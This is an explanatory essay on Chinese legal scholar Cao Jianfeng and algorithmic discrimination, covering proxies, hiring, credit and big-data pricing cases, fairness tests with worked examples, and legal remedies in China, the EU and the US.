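# Cao Jianfeng on Algorithmic Discrimination and Fairness in AI

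## Who Cao Jianfeng is and what he means by algorithmic discrimination

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), also known in English as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar of the internet and artificial intelligence. One problem in his field is algorithmic discrimination (算法歧视), which occurs when an automated decision treats a person or group worse without justification. An automated decision is one that software makes wholly or mainly by itself, such as a credit score or a ranking of job applicants.

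Cao holds a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics. He was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute, the in-house think tank of the company that runs WeChat, from 2015 to 2026 and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School, according to his Berggruen Institute profile page, *Jianfeng Cao*. He sits on the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and has spoken at ACM FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. His interest in ethics dates back to at least July 2018, when ChinaFile (2018), an online magazine about China, listed AI governance and ethics first among his subjects, ahead of self-driving cars, legal technology, intellectual property and data protection.

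A platform company has practical reasons to employ a lawyer on such questions. Tencent uses AI in its games, social networks and content services, and Tencent Research Institute's slides *Tencent AI and ethics* (2020) presented ethics as a way of "rebuilding trust in digital society". According to Cao's World Economic Forum biography, *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*, his mix of industry experience, contact with policymakers and academic ties gives him a holistic view. That may well be true, but for eleven years his employer also had a commercial stake in how strictly the state would regulate algorithms, which may have influenced the remedies he and his former colleagues recommend.

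### The texts

Cao's writings on discrimination are much harder to confirm than his career. The earliest appears to be a 2016 article, 《人工智能：机器歧视及应对之策》 ("Artificial intelligence: machine discrimination and how to respond to it"), which may have appeared in the journal 信息安全与通信保密 (*Information Security and Communications Privacy*). "Machine discrimination" (机器歧视) is an older term for algorithmic discrimination. The article's argument is unconfirmed, as is whether Cao wrote a chapter in the institute's 2017 book on AI.

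In July 2018 he took part in a written discussion, ChinaFile's *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?*, but the editors asked about privacy, state control and competition with Silicon Valley. The most promising title in English is "From sexism to hiring inequity, how does AI treat people fairly?", which Tencent Research Institute dates 9 April 2020. The institute names no author for it, for the slides of the same month, or for the report on explainable AI that it announced in January 2022 in *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022) ("Tencent releases China's first explainable AI report"). Cao worked there throughout and may have contributed to any of these, but a colleague could equally have written them.

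Cao's wording of the definition, the causes he would name and his answer to critics therefore remain unconfirmed. But the concept is well established among other Chinese writers, and the parts of it described here come from them or from researchers abroad.

### What the term covers

In *算法歧视的成因、认定与治理* ("The causes, identification and governance of algorithmic discrimination"), Xu Yanhui, a company lawyer, uses 算法歧视 to mean discrimination that arises when organisations use machine-learning models to make automated decisions. Machine-learning software derives its rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The quality of the rule depends on the examples and on the design of the model, and Xu traces discrimination to both.

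"Bias" is a broader term than "discrimination". Gu and Guo (2025), in *算法偏误的公共治理* ("The public governance of algorithmic bias"), use 算法偏误 to cover the under-representation of some groups, higher error rates in recognising them, and policies that fit them badly. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, likewise counts inaccurate or uneven performance as bias, alongside outright discrimination. The difference matters to a lawyer. A face-recognition program that fails more often on darker skin is biased even before anyone uses it. Once a bank uses the program to decide who may open an account, particular people get worse treatment and can ask for a justification.

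Discrimination law usually starts from a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race on which the law forbids or limits different treatment. The plainest violation is a rule that uses the trait directly, as when an employer instructs its software to mark women down. The harder form is disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. Li (2021), in *算法歧视消费者* ("Algorithmic discrimination against consumers"), argues that ending differential treatment serves fairness to the individual, while attention to disparate impact (差别性影响) serves justice in outcomes, and wants regulators to combine the two. These aims can conflict, because a rule that treats every applicant identically may still produce very unequal results, and an employer who corrects the results may have to treat some applicants differently.

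Machine learning makes disparate impact common because of proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that reveals a protected attribute closely enough to stand in for it. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on its own past decisions and leaves sex out of the data. Equal numbers of men and women apply. Forty per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men have a gap of a year or more in their employment, mainly because more of the women stopped work to raise children. The employer's recruiters used to hire 30 per cent of applicants without a gap and 10 per cent of applicants with one, and the model reproduces that pattern. The offer rates are then:

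- women: 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%
- men: 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%

The model never received anyone's sex, but four out of five applicants with a gap are women, so a penalty on gaps mostly affects women. The recruiters could have caused this just by disliking gaps, without being hostile to women.

Whether these figures amount to discrimination depends on whether the employer has a good reason for the penalty. It has none if people who took time out do the job as well as anyone else. If skills do fade quickly in that line of work, the employer has an argument, and the question is then whether a short skills test would serve the same purpose with less harm to women.

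Deleting the gap from the data may not help much, because part-time work, job titles and the dates of past promotions can carry some of the same information. Moritz Hardt and colleagues called these overlapping signals "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and for that reason rejected "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it ignores protected attributes. Volunteers copied the passage into *演算法歧視案例* ("Cases of algorithmic discrimination", 2017), the working notes of the Taiwanese civic-technology group g0v, so the point was circulating in Chinese-language discussion by then.

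### Why an algorithm is not neutral

Software applies the same rule to everybody, but the rule itself can be unfair. Consistency therefore does little to show that software is neutral or free of prejudice. An account of algorithmic discrimination has to explain how an unfair rule gets into a system that nobody designed to be unfair.

The most familiar source of algorithmic discrimination is past data. A hiring model learns whom earlier recruiters chose rather than who was good at the job, so it also learns the recruiters' mistakes. Data can also mislead without any prejudice behind it, if it is out of date or contains few examples of some group. The Tencent slides call for data that is "accurate, up-to-date, complete, relevant, unbiased and representative", and a failure on any of these counts could disadvantage somebody.

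Designers make choices even earlier. An employer who wants "good staff" has to pick something a computer can measure, such as sales figures, managers' ratings or staying for two years. Each choice favours different people. A target of staying two years counts against anyone likely to take a career break, however well they work. Xu Yanhui therefore wants rules for the whole process, from defining the problem to collecting data, training the system and using it. *AI bias isn't just an error in the algorithm*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, similarly describes bias as a chain of human decisions.

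The choice of what to test belongs in that chain too. CSIRO warns that a system can look fair on each identity separately and still disadvantage people who belong to several groups. For example, a model might select 30 per cent of women under forty, 20 per cent of women over forty, 20 per cent of men under forty and 30 per cent of men over forty. If the four groups are equal in size, the selection rate is 25 per cent for women, for men and for both age groups. Separate checks on sex and age would show no disparity, even though the model selects older women and younger men a third less often than everyone else.

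Feedback can then make an initial error permanent. Gu and Guo list users' feedback loops as one of three causes of bias, along with the algorithm's logic and the limits of human rationality. In the hiring example, the employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. Say 500 applicants with gaps apply each year, and a stricter version of the model cuts the number hired from 50 to 5. The next version has only five cases that could show the penalty was a mistake, and one bad hire among them would seem to justify the penalty. Rejected applicants are also worse off the next time they apply, because their gaps are longer.

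Opacity is a different kind of cause because it hides harm more than it creates it. Xu Yanhui describes algorithmic discrimination as concealed and hard to establish. A woman whom the model turns down sees only her own rejection, and most applicants of either sex are rejected. The harm is visible only when 22 per cent is compared with 28 per cent, and she has no access to those figures. Even an investigator who had them would need roughly 800 women and 800 men for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A small employer could use such a model for years without leaving enough evidence to prove discrimination.

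In *在伦理之前* ("Before Ethical Thoughts"), Xu Meng, a philosopher at Wuhan University, objects to the moral tone of arguments like these. Xu argues that dependence on data, bias and the "black box" are inherent technical defects of machine learning, not the result of a lack of ethical care, and that critics who judge them first by ethical standards ask too much of the technology. This is a fair warning against assuming that someone meant harm whenever a result is skewed, but it works less well as a defence of the people who deploy the system. Disparate impact does not depend on bad intent. An employer who knows that a model has an inherent defect still chooses to let it rank applicants, and people also choose what the model is trained to predict.

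### Whether human judgement is any better

People discriminate too, and a recruiter's mind is harder to inspect than a model. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) use this fact to argue for algorithms in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Courts often cannot tell whether a person has discriminated, because human decisions are ambiguous. A recruiter who rejected a woman with a career gap can say that she interviewed badly, and may sincerely believe it, but cannot repeat the interview with the gap removed. An investigator can do almost exactly that with a model by changing one entry for the same applicants, running them through it again, and counting how many results change. The investigator can also measure whether a fairer rule, such as dropping the penalty on gaps, would make the employer's predictions of job performance slightly worse, which gives people a number to debate.

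This is a serious objection to anyone who treats automation as the source of the problem. But Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the transparency appears only "with the appropriate requirements in place". Somebody has to keep the training data and the old versions of the model, and somebody outside the company needs the right to test them. The investigator must also know which applicants were women to compare their offers with those made to men. An employer that never recorded sex, perhaps because it believed this made its model fair, leaves the investigator without the simplest way to check.

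Scale also weakens the comparison. An applicant rejected by one recruiter may succeed with another whose prejudices differ, but if fifty employers buy the same model, she gets the same answer from all of them.

Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, calls the contest between human and machine "a red herring" because AI mirrors the society that produces it. That is a good reply to a company that excuses its model by pointing to worse recruiters. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether the company may replace those recruiters with the model, because that decision requires comparing the two, which requires the records.

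## The cases in hiring, credit and pricing

The best clue to the cases Cao used is EdrawMind's *Artificial Intelligence Machine Discrimination and Countermeasures* (2023), an unsigned outline on a mind-map website. It summarises, in machine-translated English, an article with the same title as his presumed 2016 piece. Only the shared title links the outline to Cao, though it mentions events of October 2016, which fits the timing. It argues that automated decisions are not fair by default and that engineers should design fairness in. Nearly all its examples are American. Google showed men more advertisements for well-paid jobs than it showed women, and Black people's names were more likely to bring up advertisements hinting at a criminal record. COMPAS, a criminal risk score, rated Black defendants as high-risk more often. The outline mentions credit only in passing and does not mention big-data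 price discrimination.

### Hiring

The outline's one-line result on job advertising almost certainly refers to an experiment that Amit Datta, Michael Carl Tschantz and Anupam Datta published in 2015. Their program opened 1,000 fresh browser sessions, set the user's sex on Google to male in half of them and female in the other half, and visited the same job sites in each. It then recorded the advertisements that Google placed on a news site. An advertisement for a coaching service that promised jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the simulated men and 318 times to the simulated women. The program had assigned sex at random and treated the sessions identically otherwise, so the sex setting must have caused the gap.

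The advertiser was selling career coaching, so "job ads" is a loose description. Datta and colleagues also could not tell who was responsible. The coaching service may have asked for men, Google's software may have learned that men clicked more often, or other advertisers may have outbid the service for women's attention. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of such outbidding in 2019 with a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology, which they ran in 191 countries. They aimed it at both sexes, but over 20 per cent more men than women saw it, because women cost more to reach. This can happen without anyone involved preferring men, and a woman who never saw the advertisement would find it hard to identify whom to sue.

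Amazon's recruiting tool is better known, but Reuters broke that story in 2018, so it cannot come from a 2016 article. According to Cornerstone OnDemand's retelling, *Amazon's AI recruiting troubles aren't unique and they're not all bad either*, Amazon trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The models marked down terms specific to women and applicants from two women's colleges, and Amazon scrapped the tool. Cornerstone sells recruitment software, which may be why it defends such tools in the title. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters's informants said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of the tool.

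Companies often buy such tools hoping to avoid their recruiters' prejudices. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Fairness* (2025), a teaching case from the University of Texas, starts from in-group bias, people's tendency to favour others like themselves. Language models are also biased, but not simply in the same way as Amazon's tool. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested sex and race. The models scored women higher than men with similar experience, education and skills, but scored Black men lower. At a given cut-off, this changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The effect on one application is small, but a large employer may screen tens of thousands. The models were already old by 2026, so the size and even the direction of the effect may differ in current ones.

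The same problem could easily arise in China. In a 2023 survey cited by Chatham House (2024), 91.58 per cent of participating companies in Shanghai used AI-enabled software or services in recruitment. Nationwide, only a third of employers with more than 1,000 staff used AI tools for it. Companies keen on AI may have been more likely to take part in the Shanghai survey, or it may have counted ordinary software as AI. Cai, in *Chinese state media warn AI could worsen job discrimination*, describes a warning in the official *Economic Daily* about "algorithmic bias and discrimination" in AI interviews, mainly over sex and age. China's Employment Promotion Law lists ethnicity, race, sex and religious belief among the forbidden grounds for discrimination, but does not name age.

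The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. This would cover a tool like Amazon's, though arguably not an advertisement for coaching. Suppliers of high-risk systems must check their training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. Employers can confirm the current date in the amended text.

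In the United States, the case to watch is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let his age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged forty and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. If the agency theory survives, rejected applicants will be able to sue the software company instead of suing each employer separately.

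### Credit and criminal risk scores

The outline contains no lending case. It says that people increasingly live in a "score-based society" and lists credit and loans among the areas where algorithms make decisions. It also includes "equality of opportunity", a fairness test that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 and illustrated with lending data. A lender passes the test if people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group.

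Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, and calculated what different rules would cost a lender. The most profitable policy set a separate cut-off score for each racial group. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3 per cent of that profit, and equality of opportunity earned 92.8 per cent. Approving the same share of every group, regardless of who would repay, earned only 69.8 per cent. These figures come from a simulation on old scores, so banks should not expect the same results, but they suggest that some kinds of fairness cost lenders far less than others.

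A 2025 case shows how a proxy can enter a credit score. The attorney general of Massachusetts accused Earnest, a student lender, of using the default rate at an applicant's college as an input. With that input, a graduate of a college where 15 per cent of former students default on their loans would get a lower score than a graduate of a college where 3 per cent do, even if both had the same income and a clean repayment record. The attorney general argued that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and Earnest settled for $2.5 million. The settlement did not resolve whether the college's default rate predicts anything useful once the lender knows the applicant's own record.

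The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. A lender that refuses an applicant must generally tell her within 30 days of receiving her completed application, and must either give the specific main reasons or explain that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that her score was too low. A proper notice to the graduate with the lower score would mention her college's default rate if that was a main reason, and she could then challenge it. She still would not learn how often the lender refuses white applicants. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate-impact claims from the regulation that implements the Act. Without them, federal law would offer little protection against an input like the default rate unless the lender had chosen it to exclude a group, and enforcement would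 fall mostly to states such as Massachusetts.

The outline gives COMPAS more space than credit. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among those with no new offence, COMPAS had rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as higher-risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a rating meant much the same for both races: about 63 per cent of the Black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants rated higher-risk reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct. More of the Black defendants had a new offence on record, and a score that is equally predictive for two groups will usually give more false alarms in the group with the higher rate. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, warns that no single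 criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness. The outline lists only ProPublica's charge, although Northpointe had replied by July 2016.

### Pricing

Big-data price discrimination (大数据杀熟) is the Chinese name for using customers' data to charge some of them, often loyal ones, more for the same thing. Scandals over the practice broke in the late 2010s and involved the shopping site Taobao and the travel site Trip.com, according to *Artificial intelligence, fairness and digital regulation*, from IIASA, a research institute in Austria. No signed text by Cao on the subject has been found, though he may well have written one, since the Berggruen Institute credits him with dozens of papers and commentaries.

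The closest example in the outline is a complaint that Amazon hid shipping costs. ProPublica reported in 2016 that Amazon left out shipping when it ranked its own products and those of sellers who paid for its delivery services, which made them look cheaper than they were. This practice misleads shoppers, but it does not charge regular customers more than new ones.

Li divides the Chinese practice into three stages: collecting information, targeting offers at particular people, and setting individual prices. A travel app might record that a customer always books the same hotel chain and never looks at rival offers. It infers that she will accept a higher price, and either raises the price she sees or withholds a coupon that others receive. A withheld coupon is harder to spot because the list price stays the same. Wen and Zhu (2025), in *从消费者权到个人信息保护* ("From consumer rights to personal information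 protection"), report that platforms have excluded regular customers from promotions during the annual "Double 11" sales.

In a 2019 survey by the Beijing Consumers Association, 88.32 per cent of respondents thought big-data price discrimination was common and 56.92 per cent said they had experienced it. The association later asked what form it takes, according to Chongqing Evening News' *APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024) ("Hotel-booking app hit by big-data price discrimination"). The most common answer was different discounts for different users (61.21 per cent), followed by prices that rise after repeated viewing (45.76 per cent) and different prices at the same moment (36.92 per cent). These figures do not measure how often platforms do it, because customers rarely see what others paid. Xu and Cheng (2022), in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The algorithm paradox and institutional responses"), conducted a large-scale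 survey of users and found that people's concern about algorithms was often at odds with how they used them.

Individual complaints have the same weakness. A *Legal Daily* journalist, whose report Chongqing Evening News carried, searched for the same hotel room in Sanya from two accounts. The app quoted 2,910 yuan a night to a gold member and 2,699 yuan to an ordinary one, and customer service explained the 211-yuan gap as a discount for new users. Another newspaper report, *大数据杀熟为何屡禁不止* (2024) ("Why big-data price discrimination persists despite the bans"), describes a passenger whose taxi fare rose from 11 to 13 yuan within a minute, and a traveller who saw the price of a flight drop from 610 to 480 yuan just after paying. These changes could be price discrimination or responses to demand, which changes by the minute for taxis and flights. An investigator could separate the two explanations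 with the method of the Google experiment, by querying the same room at the same second from hundreds of accounts with randomly assigned histories, but building up those histories would require buying many hotel nights.

An ordinary customer has no such resources. Liu Xinyu, a lawyer who spoke to Xinmin Weekly (2023), doubts that most people would be sure of their legal position or find the time to sue. If they do sue, the platform may offer five or even ten air tickets to avoid a judgment, and most customers accept. Wen and Zhu find that consumers very rarely win.

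A "diamond member" of Ctrip, the Chinese travel platform behind Trip.com, did win her case. She had paid 2,889 yuan for a hotel stay and learned at the hotel that the actual price was about half that. HKU Business School's *算法孿生* ("Algorithmic twins") describes the 2021 case, in which a court in Zhejiang ruled for her. But the court relied on Ctrip's broken promise of preferential prices for diamond members, so she did not have to prove that an algorithm had used her data to set the price. The case would be much less useful to customers without such a promise.

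The rules themselves look strict. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and to produce fair results, and forbids "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices and other terms of trade. Wen and Zhu regard it as the central provision against the practice. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, bar platforms from using a consumer's preferences or buying habits for such treatment. The Personal Information Protection Law also requires a company to prove it was not at fault, but only after the customer has shown that it infringed her rights. Since July 2024, consumer regulations have also barred businesses from charging different prices on the same terms without the customer's knowledge, which avoids some of the argument over what is "unreasonable".

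That argument is partly economic. Jiao (2025), in *算法个性化定价的反垄断法立场与分析路径* ("Antitrust positions on algorithmic personalised pricing"), opposes a blanket ban under antitrust law, because personal prices can let people with less to spend buy things they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a hotel room costs a platform 200 yuan to provide, five regulars would pay 500 yuan and five occasional customers would pay 300. With a single price, the platform makes a profit of 1,500 yuan by charging 500 and only 1,000 yuan by charging 300, so it charges 500 and the occasional customers don't book. With personal prices, the occasional customers get rooms at 300 yuan and the regulars still pay 500. If there were twenty occasional customers instead of five, the best single price would be 300 yuan and everyone would already get a room, so personal prices would only make each regular pay 200 yuan more.

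Wang (2026), in *算法个性化定价规制的逻辑转换* ("The changing logic of regulating algorithmic personalised pricing"), largely dismisses the efficiency argument. Wang sees better-informed companies systematically taking money that customers would otherwise have kept, and wants preventive rules centred on transparency. The hotel example lends this position practical support, because a regulator cannot tell the harmless market from the harmful one without knowing what single price the platform would have charged, and the platform holds the data needed to work that out.

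HKU Business School warns that equal prices can encourage tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without any agreement. A platform that offers a discount to win over a competitor's customers must then give its existing customers the same discount, so it has less reason to offer one.

In January 2026, after the Zhejiang ruling, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Ctrip for suspected abuse of a dominant position. According to Wang, the investigation mainly concerns Ctrip's control over hotels' prices, and price discrimination against customers is a smaller part of it. One guesthouse owner whose prices Ctrip sets or changes said he usually compares rooms on two phones when he travels.

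### What cases about race and sex leave out

The difference between being turned down and being overcharged is bigger than the difference between countries. There is some support for treating race and sex as Western concerns and consumers' data as the Chinese one. Tech Policy Press' *Tackling Global AI Hiring Bias* reviewed 265 papers on bias in AI hiring and found that American, European and Chinese researchers approach the problem differently, and a researcher told IIASA that privacy is the most common concern in Chinese writing on AI ethics. But Chinese authors also write about inherited social inequality. Mao and Guo (2026), in the abstract of *迈向算法正义* ("Towards algorithmic justice"), trace algorithmic discrimination to older social discrimination and want automated decisions to take protected traits into account. American officials also treat algorithms as a consumer problem. Slaughter,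 Kopec and Batal (2021), in *Algorithms and Economic Justice*, discuss how the Federal Trade Commission could use its existing powers to protect consumers from them.

Amazon's hiring model underrated women, and better data about their work might have corrected the error. A pricing model harms regular customers when it correctly predicts how much they will pay, so more accurate data makes the harm worse. Someone who learned about algorithmic discrimination only from American cases like Amazon's would look for a mistake in the pricing model and might not find one.

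Such a person would also compare the wrong people. If an app overcharges loyal men and loyal women by the same amount, comparing men with women shows no disparity, even though all loyal customers overpay. Discrimination law doesn't usually protect loyal customers as a group, and explaining why a company charges them more doesn't require a history of prejudice.

The two kinds of harm can overlap. In 2019 Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated that American lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than comparable borrowers on home-purchase mortgages. One explanation they offered was that lenders charge more to people who shop around less. That practice would be close to the one Chinese travellers complain of, but it would also produce a racial gap. A Chinese investigator who compared only regular customers with new ones could miss a similar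 gap between, say, older and younger customers.

British insurance is a closer foreign parallel to the Chinese practice than anything in the outline. According to HKU Business School, the Financial Conduct Authority found in 2018 that insurers charged loyal customers more even when their risk had not increased. Since 2022 the regulator has banned insurers from quoting existing customers more than new ones when they renew home or car policies. The rule covers customers whether or not they belong to a protected group.

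## His remedies and their place in AI ethics governance

The remedies associated with Cao mostly apply while engineers are building a system or when someone challenges a decision, whereas Britain's regulator protected loyal insurance customers by banning the outcome itself. No signed text confirms that Cao proposed these remedies. Two appear in the mind-map outline that probably summarises his 2016 article: engineers should design fairness into a system, and they can test it for equality of opportunity. Audits, impact assessments and a right to challenge decisions come from ARCC, Tencent's four principles for AI (available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable), which Tencent Research Institute published without naming him.

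### Building fairness into the system

The simplest technical remedy is better data. Before training a hiring model, the developer counts the examples from each group, compares each group's share with its expected share of applicants, and collects more examples from underrepresented groups. The model should then wrongly reject fewer applicants from those groups. But even representative data can reflect past recruiters' prejudices.

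Bias testing can catch discrimination in a model that ranks applicants. The developer runs a set of applications through the model before release and after every update, then compares the results by group. If the gap between groups is too wide, the developer can add a fairness constraint. Training normally searches for the rule that makes the fewest errors, and the constraint restricts that search to rules that keep the gap below some limit, such as two percentage points. Applicants benefit without having to complain or even know that a model ranked them.

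The developer still has to decide which gap to measure. Equality of opportunity, Hardt and colleagues' test, requires a lender to satisfy

P(approved | creditworthy, group A) = P(approved | creditworthy, group B)

where the vertical bar means "given that the applicant is". Suppose a lender receives 200 applications from group A and 400 from group B, and uses the same threshold for both at first. It then lowers the threshold for group B.

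| | Group A | Group B, same threshold | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Other applicants approved | 10 of 100 | 15 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Overall approval rate | 45% | 18.75% | 27.5% |

If the lender uses one threshold for both groups, it fails the test, because it approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group A but only 60 per cent in group B. Lowering the threshold for group B fixes that. The lender still fails another common test, equal approval rates, because it approves 45 per cent of all applicants in group A and 27.5 per cent in group B.

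The lender could pass both tests only by making bad loans. To approve 45 per cent of group B while still accepting 80 of its creditworthy applicants, it would have to accept 100 of the 300 who aren't creditworthy. That is a third of them, compared with a tenth in group A, and many would end up with debts they couldn't repay. Half of group A is creditworthy but only a quarter of group B, so even a lender that judged everyone correctly would approve the two groups at different rates.

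The lower threshold adds 20 good loans and 15 bad ones, so the lender gains only if the loss on a bad loan is less than about 1.33 times the profit on a good one. It also makes approval mean something different in each group, since 89 per cent of approved applicants in group A are creditworthy, but only 73 per cent in group B. The dispute over the COMPAS risk score was about this kind of conflict.

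There is no evidence that Cao addressed which test of fairness to use. ARCC calls for developers to eliminate bias but doesn't specify a test. According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, choosing one requires moral reasoning and knowledge of the field. For a lender with reliable repayment records, equality of opportunity seems the better test. The case for equal approval rates is stronger where the records reflect discrimination, for instance if past lenders charged one group more and so pushed more of its members into default.

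A lender can't set a lower threshold for group B without knowing who belongs to it. Mao and Guo would accept this, since they want protected traits used in the decision itself. In their abstract, they also call for special treatment that recognises differences between groups, and for giving minorities more say in algorithmic decisions. They blame society more than technical faults, so cleaner data could never be enough for them. They also warn against turning diversity into a weapon.

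Applicants in group A just below their own threshold would object to seeing someone in group B get a loan with the same score. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to set thresholds by race. A narrower option is to use protected traits only for testing. The EU's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions and only when other data will not do. The lender could then look for a single rule that narrows the gap and apply it to everyone. This is a safer first step, although it may not close the whole gap. Mao and Guo's article appeared in February 2026, and Cao is not known to have replied.

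### Rights for the person affected

A model that passes its tests will still wrongly reject some people. The best-known legal response is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A loan refusal can qualify. A company may still automate such decisions if doing so is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

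The word "solely" could have let companies avoid the right by having an employee accept whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by ruling that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2016, early enough for Cao to have used it in his article that year, but whether he did is unconfirmed.

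Chinese law now grants similar rights. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their interests, and can refuse a decision made by automation alone. If a model rejected an applicant because of a career gap, she could learn the reason and ask for a person to review her work. Human review may not help her if the recruiter also counts career gaps against applicants.

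Impact assessments and audits do not depend on her complaining. The same law requires a company to carry out an assessment before it uses personal data for automated decisions. The company must consider whether the processing is lawful and necessary, what risks it creates for people and whether the safeguards match those risks, and must keep the report for at least three years. An assessment might predict that a penalty on gaps will hurt women, and a later audit would check the model's results to find out whether it did. Since May 2025, Chinese companies that handle the personal data of more than 10 million people have had to audit their compliance with data-protection rules at least every two years. They may conduct these audits themselves, though, and the assessment rules do not specifically require anyone to compare results by group.

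Liability is the least developed of these remedies. In its slides on ARCC, Tencent Research Institute promises "relief and remedy for victims" and makes humans responsible for AI, but doesn't settle whether the developer, the employer that bought the model or someone else should pay. In 2017 Cao and Jason Si, later the institute's dean, published 《论人工智能的民事责任》 ("On civil liability for artificial intelligence"), which takes self-driving cars and intelligent robots as its starting point. Rules for cars would need changing before they helped a rejected job applicant, who may not know that an algorithm treated her unfairly, while a crash victim knows that she has been hurt and roughly what hit her. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

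### Fairness under ARCC

Pony Ma, Tencent's founder, proposed the four principles in 2018. Si (2019) explained them in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI*, placing fairness under "available". Si reasons that AI should serve everyone, including poor, elderly and disabled people, and that "an available AI is a fair AI".

Non-discrimination fits oddly under "available". Availability is about who can use a product, while discrimination often harms people who are not its users. For example, employers use hiring models, but the people harmed could be applicants. A loan app could also reach every village in China and still refuse villagers unfairly. The slides partly address this by listing non-discrimination again under "comprehensible", among the rights people should be able to exercise, next to the right to challenge decisions.

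The slides list possible mechanisms against bias under "available": transparency, quality review, impact assessment, audits, supervision and ethical review. They don't include a timetable or assign responsibility for the work. The method is ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a system during development. Si describes it as finding and removing bias at that stage. The slides derive it from privacy by design, which Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed in the 1990s. The EU later made privacy by design a legal duty in its data-protection regulation. Ethics by design is a harder duty to define. An engineer can check whether a program collects a phone number it doesn't need, but can't check whether a loan model is fair until someone has chosen between tests like the two in the lending example.

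The slides also recommend federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Two hospitals could improve a diagnostic tool this way without exchanging patients' records. The method protects privacy, but it can make bias harder to find, because no single tester sees all the cases.

ARCC's most practical idea is graded transparency, in which the developer gives each audience the information it needs and can understand, after considering intellectual property, privacy and safety. For example, a rejected borrower would get the main reasons for the decision, a regulator would get technical details, and a rival lender would get nothing. Tencent Research Institute's web version of the principles describes this as "explanation rather than technological transparency".

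The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in February 2025, in the case of a customer who was refused a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company must describe in plain terms how it used her data, which a complicated formula does not do. Showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs her interests against the company's. Under ARCC, by contrast, the company seems to do that weighing itself. Neither kind of explanation gives her the comparison between groups that would reveal discrimination.

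Shen Weiwei (2019), a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, doubts that transparency deserves its prominence. In *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the principle of algorithmic transparency"), Shen defines transparency as disclosing source code, inputs and outputs before anything goes wrong. Such disclosure can do harm. If an airport published how it chooses passengers for extra checks, terrorists could learn to avoid being selected. Google stopped disclosing how it ranked websites after spammers exploited the rules. Disclosure can also be useless. The Heartbleed security flaw went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read, and the engineers who built the Go program AlphaGo could not have explained each of its moves because they played far worse than it did.

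Shen would rather hold companies accountable for results. The main example is file-sharing software, where American judges eventually considered whether a service had contributed to copyright infringement instead of whether it had a central server. For suspected discrimination in airport checks, Shen likewise recommends accountability afterwards rather than publishing the algorithm.

Much of this criticism does not apply to ARCC, because graded transparency does not require anyone to publish code. Shen also counts explanation, audits and testing among the after-the-fact measures, and ARCC includes all of them. The comparison with file-sharing is also weak, because a record company could find copies of its songs by searching online, while a rejected applicant has no way to find the other rejections. An investigator also needs a company's old models and records, so accountability afterwards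 depends on requiring companies beforehand to keep them.

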